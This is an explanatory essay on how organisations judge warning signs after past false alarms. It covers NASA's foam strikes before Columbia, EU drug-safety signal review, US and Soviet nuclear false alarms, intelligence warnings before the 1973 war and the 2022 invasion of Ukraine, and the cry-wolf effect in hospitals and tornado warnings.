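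The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%, including Columbia's last flight and two losses nobody had noticed until the Board asked NASA to check its old images. The flight after the October loss shows how easily a lack of evidence can be mistaken for a lack of problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process* reported that the flight had no problems with falling insulation, but the shuttle had launched at night and nobody had obtained pictures of the foam.

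NASA could have estimated the danger without relying on its record of safe landings. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated the chance that a tile would come off, its neighbours would follow, heat would burn through the gap and a vital system would fail. They put the chance of losing an orbiter this way at about 1 in 1,000 per flight and attributed roughly 40% of it to debris. They also found that 15% of the tiled area accounted for about 85% of the risk. A long series of harmless strikes was therefore weak evidence about the next one, which might hit a worse place. Their study covered only the tiles, so it did not assess the panels on the front edge of the wing, where foam struck Columbia in 2003 and broke one.

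An even older study, from about 1979, gave a more direct warning. It predicted that pieces of foam weighing up to 2.5 pounds could come off the bipod and damage the tiles, as the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported after the accident. NASA therefore had an account of how the damage could happen, and an estimate of how heavy the foam could be, before the first shuttle flew.

### Columbia's last flight

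Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the left ramp hit its left wing. According to Spaceflight Now, the photographic analysts had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in its ascent. They decided to ask for pictures of the damage.

People at NASA later described the strike in opposite ways. In a case study of the accident, NASA (2013) reports that the strike was classified as out-of-family, which triggered written rules for coordinating the agency's engineers with its contractors' engineers. But Michael Kostelnik, a senior NASA manager, told the Los Angeles Times that the piece was probably bigger than any before it but not "out of family" with previous problems. He seems to have been comparing the type of event, while the analysts compared its size and timing.

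The label made little difference to what happened next. In 1988 mission controllers had asked the Atlantis crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on this flight, and managers declined to request pictures of the shuttle in orbit or have the crew look for damage. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

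### O-rings and the normalisation of deviance

NASA had made a similar mistake before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded the rings on several earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and managers took this as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that cold could stop the rings from sealing. The shuttle still launched the next morning, which was unusually cold. A joint leaked, and all seven people aboard died.

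The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, pointed out that NASA had not designed the O-rings to erode. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted him seventeen years later. Managers had treated the eroded rings as something like false alarms because no disaster followed. But each eroded ring showed that the joint was not working as designed, even if the shuttle came home. The two cases differ in that the cold on the morning of Challenger's launch was a new condition, which gave even a manager who trusted the rings' record a reason to doubt it. No such change preceded Columbia's last launch.

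The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes her account, in which people gradually redefine something abnormal as normal. They find a departure from the design, decide it is acceptable, and then compare the next departure with what they have already accepted. She also argued that poor communication between the layers of NASA's administration, which she called "structural secrecy", made the problem worse.

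Judging each event against the last accepted one can allow a large change without anyone approving it. Suppose managers accept any strike up to 20% bigger than the biggest so far. After ten such steps, they could accept a strike about six times the size of the first. The pieces of foam from the ramp did not grow steadily like this, but the labels did become milder. Checking each strike against the original design rule would have prevented that.

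Critics of Vaughan usually say that she lets the people in charge off too lightly. If managers had sincerely come to see foam as normal, they were not knowingly gambling with anyone's life. But the photographic analysts did object in October 2002, and the managers who overruled them had a schedule to keep. NASA needed ten launches in under 16 months to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and its headquarters had sent staff a screensaver that counted down to the date. Vaughan's defenders can reply that such pressure is part of how an organisation comes to see a risk as normal, which may explain the decision but doesn't excuse the managers for ignoring a recommendation they had received. The Columbia report's support for her ideas adds little independent evidence, because Vaughan largely wrote its chapter on the subject.

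Hindsight is a bigger problem for anyone judging a new signal. Every complicated machine departs from its design somewhere, and most of these departures never hurt anyone. If people speak of normalised deviance only after an accident, they can't use the idea to decide beforehand which departures to worry about.

NASA's definition of in-family is a better test, because it required engineers to have analysed and understood the problem. They hadn't understood the foam loss. NASA could not explain why the left ramp shed foam and the right one apparently did not. Tests after the accident indicated that two supposed main causes of foam loss could not operate under launch conditions. An engineer could have applied NASA's definition in 2002 without knowing what would happen to Columbia.

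### What counts as a new drug signal?

In drug safety, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests "a new potentially causal association, or a new aspect of a known association" between a drug and an event, and that is likely enough to be worth checking. The event can be a benefit, but regulators mostly look for harm. A new aspect might be a change in how often a known side effect occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects.

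This part of the definition covers cases that NASA's labels miss. Doctors have long known that clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can dangerously reduce white blood cells. In 2025 regulators still treated new information about that risk as a signal, which led to new wording in the product information and a letter to doctors. On the same principle, a foam strike of a familiar type but unprecedented size would count as new.

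A signal goes through five steps, and what counts as new changes along the way.

| Step | Who decides | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agency, national regulators or the drug's maker | A drug and a reaction that appear together in a way that deserves a closer look |
| Validation | Whoever detected the signal | A possible link, or a change in a known one, with enough evidence to justify more analysis |
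| Confirmation | One member of the EU's drug-safety committee, or a lead country, within 30 days | Something that the product information and other reviews don't already cover; after an earlier review, "substantial new evidence" |
| Prioritisation | The committee | Novelty matters less here, because urgency depends on the possible harm to patients |
| Assessment | The committee, with one member leading | A risk that all the available data indicate is new or has changed |

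During validation, reviewers check what regulators already know and how strong the new evidence is. They look for reactions that began soon after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it and returned when the patient resumed. They also ask whether larger doses cause more reactions, whether there is a plausible mechanism and whether something else could explain the cases.

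During an assessment, the drug's maker normally has two months to supply data, and the committee has another two to study it. If a company finds a problem too urgent for this timetable, it must notify the authorities within three working days. Regulators can also restrict a drug before they finish assessing the signal.

### Working out a reporting ratio

The EU's database of suspected side effects, EudraVigilance, received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. Regulators therefore use statistics to help choose which drug-reaction pairs to examine. A common measure, the reporting ratio, compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share among reports on other drugs.

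Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports on a drug concern liver injury, against 5,000 of 1,000,000 reports on other drugs. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is

(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 4

The calculation uses the number of reports, not the number of patients who took the drug, and many side effects go unreported. The result therefore doesn't mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely.

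Chance is unlikely to explain a ratio of 4. At the usual rate, about 5 in 1,000 reports would be of liver injury, and the probability of getting 20 or more by chance is about 1 in 3 million. But the excess could still come from a mistake in how the evidence arose, as with the faster-than-light neutrinos.

Publicity could produce the same ratio for a harmless drug. Suppose that 5 of its first 985 reports concern liver injury, which is about the normal share. A newspaper then suggests that the drug damages the liver. Doctors remember 15 patients who had liver injuries while taking it, and report these cases, which they would otherwise have attributed to something else. Liver injury now accounts for 20 of 1,000 reports, and the ratio has risen from 1 to 4 even though no more injuries have occurred.

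A change in prescribing can have the same effect. Suppose doctors start giving the drug to people with liver disease, perhaps because a new guideline recommends it. If 10% of all reports about such patients mention liver injury, whatever drug they take, then 158 reports about them would include about 16 liver injuries. The other 842 reports would include about 4 at the normal rate, which again makes 20 in 1,000. The number of injuries among the drug's users really has risen, but the drug didn't cause them.

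The ratio can also hide real harm. If a scare about headaches brings in another 3,000 reports that don't mention the liver, the 20 liver injuries become 0.5% of the drug's 4,000 reports and the ratio falls to 1. The European Medicines Agency therefore tells reviewers that they needn't investigate every high ratio, and that some combinations of drug and reaction deserve investigation even without a high ratio. Details of individual cases can help reviewers decide. Publicity can explain a rise in reports of liver injury, but it is much less likely to explain injuries that heal whenever patients stop taking the drug and return when they start again.

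### How many drug signals lead to action?

Most potential signals go no further than the first check. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They closed 894 (74.4%) without validating them, kept monitoring 99 and were still working on 175. Only 33 (2.7%) reached the EU's drug-safety committee.

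National regulators supplied another 27, so the committee considered 60 signals. By the end of the year it had reached an outcome on 39. It recommended changing the product information for 26. Another signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine. The committee considered routine monitoring sufficient for the other 12. About 69% of the signals with an outcome led to action, a far higher share than the 1,201 at the start would suggest.

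Neither the 74.4% nor the 2.7% measures how often drug signals are false alarms. Reviewers can close a signal because the reaction is already on the label, in which case the drug does cause it. Other closed signals are more like the unresolved warnings described earlier, since the evidence may still arrive. A label change doesn't prove that a signal was true either, because regulators can add a warning when they have good reason to suspect a drug but aren't certain.

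### Who decides, and who has to prove it?

At NASA, the managers who decided whether foam was an anomaly were also responsible for launching on time. In Europe, companies have to monitor their drugs and supply data, but regulators decide what to do about a confirmed signal. EFPIA, which represents the European drug industry, complained that a draft of the 2017 guideline reduced the role of companies too much, especially those that had developed the drug. The company may well know the drug best, but it stands to lose sales if the signal is real. Regulators have interests of their own, since they approved the drug and collect fees from the companies that sell it, but they don't have sales to protect.

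Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies in a pilot scheme sent regulators 61 separate notifications of signals they had found in EudraVigilance. Regulators accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one. Companies could also report signals through routine safety updates or by applying to change a label, so these figures don't show that they were bad at finding signals. A 2025 EU regulation ended the scheme, and the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) scheduled a matching update of the guideline for the second quarter of 2026.

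How an organisation classifies a problem can shift the burden of proof without anyone saying so. Managers refused to call the October 2002 foam loss an In-Flight Anomaly, a label that would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before flying again. Three months later, engineers who feared for Columbia needed evidence of damage, but managers declined to request the pictures that might have provided it.

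Validating a drug signal requires only enough evidence to justify further analysis, which is much less than proof. The drug usually stays on sale in the meantime, so patients bear the risk of any delay. That is reasonable if the reaction is rare and mild, since withdrawing a useful drug also harms people, but if the reaction is severe, it is essential to have the power to act before the assessment ends.

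### Can a dismissed signal return?

Drug safety rules allow regulators to reconsider a dismissed signal. The European Medicines Agency's guideline defines a "refuted" signal as one for which a causal link cannot be established "at that point in time". Regulators also record why they declined to confirm a signal, so a later reviewer can check whether the reason still holds.

NASA had no process that required engineers to update a hazard analysis after an anomaly. The documents for Columbia's launch review didn't even mention the unfinished inquiry into the October foam loss. NASA's rules didn't require them to, because managers had not classed the loss as an anomaly.

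The European rule that regulators need "substantial new evidence" to reopen a signal they have already reviewed stops them from repeating work, but it could also lead them to miss a real danger if they judged each small batch of reports alone. If they dismiss a signal after examining 20 cases and two more arrive every month, no single month looks substantial, yet the number of cases doubles in ten months. The guideline's wording avoids this problem because it refers to all the data since the last review. NASA, by contrast, started the count for its 99% estimate just after the previous known loss of foam, which left that loss out.

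## How have military and intelligence staffs judged warnings after earlier false alarms?

An officer who sees missiles on a warning screen has a few minutes to judge them, while drug regulators can take months over a signal. He also sees many false warnings. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conference calls that US command posts held about possible launches between January 1979 and June 1980. There were 3,703 routine calls. Another 147, or roughly one every four days, concerned detections that might threaten North America. Officers went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people, only four times. They had never held the next kind of call, which brings in the president.

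Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 149 chance that the next alarm is real after 147 false alarms and no true ones. At 98 such alarms a year, that would mean a Soviet attack about every eighteen months, which nobody believed. Officers had to judge each alarm by its own evidence and by how likely war seemed for other reasons.

### The two-sensor rule

American officers look for evidence of an attack from both satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's motor soon after launch, and ground radars, which should detect the missile itself several minutes later. Few harmless things would trigger both. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), echoes from the moon led a radar station in Greenland to report a missile attack in 1960. A satellite looking for rocket motors would not have raised that false alarm, though it can raise one over sunlight on clouds, which would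 not trigger a radar.

A silent radar is evidence against an attack only once the missiles should have come into view. Suppose that twelve minutes after a satellite alarm, the radar would have detected 95% of real attacks, and that it stays silent on 99% of safe occasions. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which divides the odds of an attack by about twenty. Three minutes after the alarm, real missiles might still be below the horizon. If so, the radar would be silent whether or not there was an attack, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1.

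The rule also works only if officers can see the sensors' own readings. Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, combined the data and sent the results to the other command posts. A fault there could make the screens show missiles when no sensor had detected any, as happened in 1979 and 1980. Officers could catch the error because the satellites and some radars also sent their readings directly to each command post.

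### Training data and a faulty chip

On 3 October 1979, a piece of falling rocket appeared on radar as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took a call about it at four in the morning. He found the call "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Five weeks later, on 9 November, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, by the National Security Archive's count. This alarm looked much more like a real attack. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes a recognisable attack on the American command system and nuclear forces appearing at three command posts. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president. Within minutes officers checked the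 raw satellite data and called the radar stations. Neither showed an attack, so the officers cancelled the alert.

The pattern was convincing because it was a simulated attack, designed to look real, that had got into the live warning system. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive describes test software that moved into the live display in a way NORAD could never reproduce. A realistic pattern is normally good evidence of a real attack, since random faults seldom produce one, but it is worthless when the fault displays a simulated attack. The agreement between command posts was worth little too, because the same computer system supplied them all. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits with making people sceptical from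 the start.

The alarms of the following year looked nothing like an attack. On 28 May 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while those at a reserve command post in Maryland showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody called a conference. At about 2:25 in the morning on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within two minutes the command had sent bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's screens showed nothing for another ten minutes, then displayed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly already landed.

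Officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for deciding the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Only the first would have exposed the simulation in November. The false data came from a 46-cent chip that put the digit 2 in place of zeros in a message NORAD sent continuously to check its communication lines. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

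The staff still took half an hour to stand down. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs a timeline in which NORAD gave the all-clear three minutes after the first false reading. Twenty-one minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. The senators explain that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The paper calls that explanation "way too generous" because the conference led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

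On 6 June the false missiles reappeared while NORAD was running the system as it had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended with no sign of an attack. By then, nobody should have treated a reading from that computer as strong evidence of an attack. The senators still thought the first alert was prudent, because an alert could be called off, but any bombers on the ground when missiles landed would be lost. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's figures with the direct readings first under most conditions.

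Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote to President Carter about these alarms in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A software change made after the 3 June alarm failed to catch the same error on 6 June, and he called the situation "very serious". He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They can both be right, since starting a bomber's engines may be premature but is still far from starting a war. But the staff relied on the sensors showing no launches, which was partly luck. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise,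 and the predicted path of one was odd enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that morning, officers checking the satellites would have found real launches. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that Soviet missile tests or a political crisis could have made the same false alarms much more dangerous.

### Stanislav Petrov's reasons

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

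Soviet officers had seen false alarms before. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes one from January 1978, when the commander of a Far East radar site was showing a senior party official how the system worked. He ran the live computer in training mode without telling headquarters, and it showed an attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. The satellites Petrov monitored had entered service only in December 1982, and their reliability was still in doubt.

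Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. This was good evidence if he was right about American plans. If 2% of real attacks would have begun with a handful of missiles, but half of the satellites' false alarms showed a handful, the likelihood ratio is 0.04 and the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 25. The argument didn't rule out an accidental launch, or a larger attack of which the satellites had so far seen only the start. Forden points out that if the same fault had caused the satellites to report hundreds of missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched its own.

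The crew had also looked at the satellite's pictures and seen no missiles. Although the pictures and the alarm came from the same source, this check appears to have been fairly independent of the actual fault. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult light, and a person looking at the pictures didn't rely on that software. Petrov couldn't have known this at the time.

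Petrov distrusted the new warning system, which was a good reason to fall back on the base rate, and he thought a sudden attack unlikely. He was probably right about that even in September 1983, though the base rate was a less reliable guide then than at most other times. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

According to Physics Today, the ground radars showed nothing unusual. That must have been weak evidence when Petrov had to decide. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) say in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that those radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites might give 30. The radars would therefore have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour even during a real attack. The crew had also checked the equipment and the software and found no fault, which suggested that the attack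 was real. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been absolutely sure, and put the odds at 50-50.

According to Forden and colleagues, the most likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds near the autumn equinox, when the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana lined up. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently also began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle.

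Podvig doubts the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alarm seems to have gone up the chain of command automatically, to officers who were used to false alarms. Soviet procedure also called for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch order. At most, the leadership would have sent a "preliminary command", which made a later launch order possible. Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack for them to strike back, so they risked less by disbelieving an alarm for a few more minutes than a country that planned to launch on warning would have.

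A later Russian alarm shows how an unusual reading can mislead. In January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It was much larger than any previous rocket from that site, and Forden says Russian radar crews thought it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Forden believes Russia was briefly poised to attack, but Podvig found no disinterested source confirming that anyone had activated the briefcase that day.

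### The October 1973 war

Doubting the alarm was the right choice in all those cases, but Israel's experience in 1973 was different. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had declared 1971 the "year of decision" and let it pass without a war. In the spring of 1973, several sources warned that Egypt would soon attack. One was Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official passing secrets to Israel. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but David Elazar, the chief of staff, prepared for it anyway. The army stayed at a higher state of readiness, called Blue-White, from April to August, which is often estimated to have cost about $10 million, and Egypt did not attack during that time. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat had planned an attack and postponed it. If he had, the warning was premature rather than false.

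In the autumn Egypt massed its army along the Suez Canal for what it called an exercise, and Syria massed its own on the Golan Heights. In early October Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two reports listing details that didn't fit an exercise and suggesting that it was a cover for war. His superior didn't send the reports on. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise would not have required. Israeli military intelligence described the preparations at length on 5 October but still concluded that war was improbable. That night Marwan told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come the next day. Israel began calling up large numbers of reserves in the morning, and the attack started at about two in the afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli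 soldiers died in the war.

The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, put much of the blame on a theory, known as "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory was based on good intelligence about Sadat's thinking, but by late 1972 he had stopped treating those weapons as a condition for war. Others put more weight on the false alarms, which had made another costly alert hard to justify.

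The best way to separate the two explanations is to look at what the same people thought in the spring. Zeira had already dismissed the warnings then, before Blue-White ended without a war, so his view can't have originated with that false alarm. Elazar's conduct is better evidence for the other explanation. In the spring he prepared for war against Zeira's advice. The uneventful summer then made Zeira's scepticism look wise, and in the autumn Elazar relied on him and put off calling up the reserves, even though there were more signs of war than in the spring.

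Zeira's successful forecast of a quiet May shouldn't have helped his reputation so much. A quiet May was almost certain if the concept was true, but it was still perhaps 80% likely if Sadat was willing to attack at some point in the next year. The forecast's success therefore raised the odds in favour of the concept by only about a quarter.

Elazar may have had another reason to trust Zeira. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira let his superiors believe that secret listening devices in Egypt were switched on and had picked up nothing, when he had not fully activated them. Zeira denied misleading anyone. If Bar-Joseph is right, the silence that reassured Elazar was worthless as evidence. The concept still seems to have done more harm than the false alarms, because it gave analysts a harmless explanation for every new sign. But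 the false alarms made the analysts' superiors less willing to overrule them.

### Russia and Ukraine, 2021–22

In the spring of 2021 Russia gathered roughly 100,000 troops near Ukraine. On 22 April it announced that they would return to their bases. Many did, but left a lot of heavy equipment behind. When troop numbers rose again that autumn, officials could treat the spring either as a false alarm or as the first stage of the same operation.

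American and British officials argued that the second build-up was different. They had secret intelligence about Russia's plans, and in early December 2021 the Washington Post reported an American assessment that Moscow was preparing an attack with up to 175,000 troops. Russia had moved its forces openly in the spring, but in the autumn it moved many of them at night, which makes little sense if the aim is to intimidate. In January 2022 troops also arrived in Belarus, whose border is a short drive from Kyiv. On 28 January Reuters reported, citing American officials, that the Russian army had moved blood supplies towards the border. Hanna Maliar, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, said the report was untrue.

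The French saw many of the same troops and drew a different conclusion. Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde after the invasion that his country's intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but assumed that Vladimir Putin would see it too. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they gave more weight to a theory about what a rational enemy would do than to evidence of what the enemy was doing. German officials also doubted that Putin had decided on a full invasion. Bruno Kahl, who ran Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when it began and had to leave by road.

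Ukrainian officials were divided. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, warned in November 2021 that Russia was preparing to attack within months. But Oleksii Reznikov, the defence minister, said in January 2022 that the number of Russian troops was similar to that of the previous spring, and President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that foreign warnings were causing panic. Zelensky had reasons to play down the danger regardless of how likely an attack was. He told the Washington Post in the summer of 2022 that a public warning the previous autumn would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. Ukrainian officials' public statements are therefore an imperfect guide to what they believed.

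Many Europeans also remembered that in 2003 the American and British governments had justified invading Iraq with intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. France and Germany had opposed that war. The memory was a fair reason to doubt the claim that Putin had decided to attack, since allies had to take the secret sources behind it largely on trust, but a poor reason to doubt the build-up itself, because anyone could count tanks and tents in commercial satellite photographs. A sceptic who set aside everything the Americans said about Putin's intentions could still reasonably have worried about the blood supplies, if he believed that report.

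American officials told allies that Russia might attack Ukraine on 16 February 2022. That day passed quietly, and Russia announced that some of its troops were withdrawing, as it had in April 2021. The warning could have been counted as another false alarm, but the invasion began eight days later. American and British agencies also made a large mistake in expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

### Why warnings look clear afterwards

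In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the United States had not foreseen Japan's attack in December 1941, although it was reading many of Japan's secret messages. She concluded that the relevant signals were buried in "noise", her term for information that pointed somewhere else or nowhere. For example, American codebreakers had decoded a request from Tokyo for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, which looked like an obvious clue after the attack. But Tokyo was also asking its agents about ships in many other ports, most of which it didn't attack. Hawaii had also had a false alarm in June 1940, when the army went on full alert for weeks and no enemy came.

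Baruch Fischhoff (1975) found the same effect in the laboratory. He had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, but gave each of them a different ending. People tended to rate the ending they were given as more probable than did people who were told no ending. Anyone who reads Siman-Tov's reports today already knows that the war came, and so may overestimate how likely it seemed at the time.

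The choice of cases makes this worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 military build-ups end in an invasion, and field hospitals appear in 90% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980.

| | Invasion | No invasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No field hospitals | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A historian who studies only the invasions finds hospitals in 18 of 20 and wonders how anyone could have missed such a clear sign. That count is accurate, but it leaves out the 98 cases in which hospitals appeared and no invasion followed. For an officer who sees hospitals before the event, an invasion follows in only 18 of 116 cases, or about 16%.

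The cases in this section are a biased sample because they are famous for how they turned out. The person who doubted the alarm was right in every nuclear case, because there were no missiles, and the doubters were wrong in 1973 and 2022, because the attacks happened. A reader's trust in doubters would therefore depend on whether they studied officers like Petrov or men like Zeira. Siman-Tov has become a hero of the intelligence literature, but nobody has counted the lieutenants who wrote similar reports about what proved to be only exercises.

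In December 1980 the CIA warned that Soviet forces were ready to enter Poland. The preparations were real, and the United States had excellent information from a Polish colonel, but the troops stayed out. It is still hard to say whether the warning was false or whether Soviet leaders changed their minds, perhaps partly because Washington had spoken up. If Putin had called off his invasion in February 2022, people would probably be arguing about the American warnings in the same way, and many would cite Iraq.

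This objection is weaker against the two-sensor rule, which doesn't depend on a handful of stories. Engineers can test how often each sensor errs and what might fool both, and American staffs used the rule to sort thousands of harmless detections. Judgements about what a foreign leader intends have no comparable record. The lesson that a theory of his motives shouldn't override signs of preparation therefore rests mainly on cases where the theory was wrong. In Poland in 1980, someone who believed the signs would have expected an invasion that never came.

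In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous and every remedy has drawbacks. If an agency that has just missed an attack tells its analysts to assume the worst, they will raise more false alarms, and their superiors will learn to discount their warnings. The agency can also appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, but people soon stop listening if that person objects every time out of duty. Betts still saw value in reform, but he thought governments should also prepare to survive surprises, since better analysis would never prevent all of them.

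## Do repeated false alarms make people stop responding?

Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when earlier false alarms make people respond less to warnings. The defence secretary Harold Brown feared this after the false missile alerts of 1980. Responding less is sometimes reasonable. Someone who is certain that every tornado warning will come true should become less certain if three in four have been false. The effect is dangerous when people discount warnings by more than the record justifies, or keep discounting them when a new signal differs in kind.

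### Shocks and alarms in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is the usual starting point, told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Measures such as heart rate showed less fear the second time. This is good evidence that a cancelled threat makes the next one less frightening, but it doesn't show that people stop responding, since a calm person may still leave a burning building.

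In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues measured how often people responded to alarms. Students worked on a demanding computer task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share that were true. Most of the rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

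Matching, which means answering the same share of alarms as are true, works badly when the alarms all look alike. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 at random. They will catch about 6 real emergencies, miss about 19, and make about 19 wasted trips. If catching one real emergency matters more than avoiding three wasted trips, they should answer every alarm. If it matters less, they should answer none.

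Unlike the villagers in the fable, the students kept responding after a few false alarms. Their response fell roughly in proportion to the alarms' predictive value. But they heard many alarms in a short time and had little to lose, unlike people who hear one tornado siren a year.

### Hospital monitors

Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but about 187 a day for each bed were audible. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

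Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to see whether false alarms affected their behaviour. Only 13% of the alarms in intensive care, and 1% of those on an ordinary ward, required action. The more useless alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. Mistrust could explain this, but so could workload, because a nurse whose patients set off many alarms is probably busy.

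Hospitals know about missed emergencies mostly from voluntary reports. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related harm between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. The true number is almost certainly higher. But the reports include alarms that staff had switched off, set wrongly or couldn't hear, so they don't show how many patients died because a nurse heard an alarm and didn't believe it.

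### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are the best-studied case outside the laboratory because weather forecasters keep good records of their false alarms. Forecasters use the "false-alarm ratio", the share of warnings that no tornado follows. This ratio is 100% minus the predictive value, and is different from the false-positive rate. It is about 75% for American tornado warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other factors such as the tornado's strength, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They had no record of how people responded to the warnings, but inferred from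 the casualties that fewer people in those areas had taken shelter.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 residents by telephone within a few weeks of 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes. Fewer people had acted on the warning in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. Their model implies that each ten-percentage-point increase in that ratio cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

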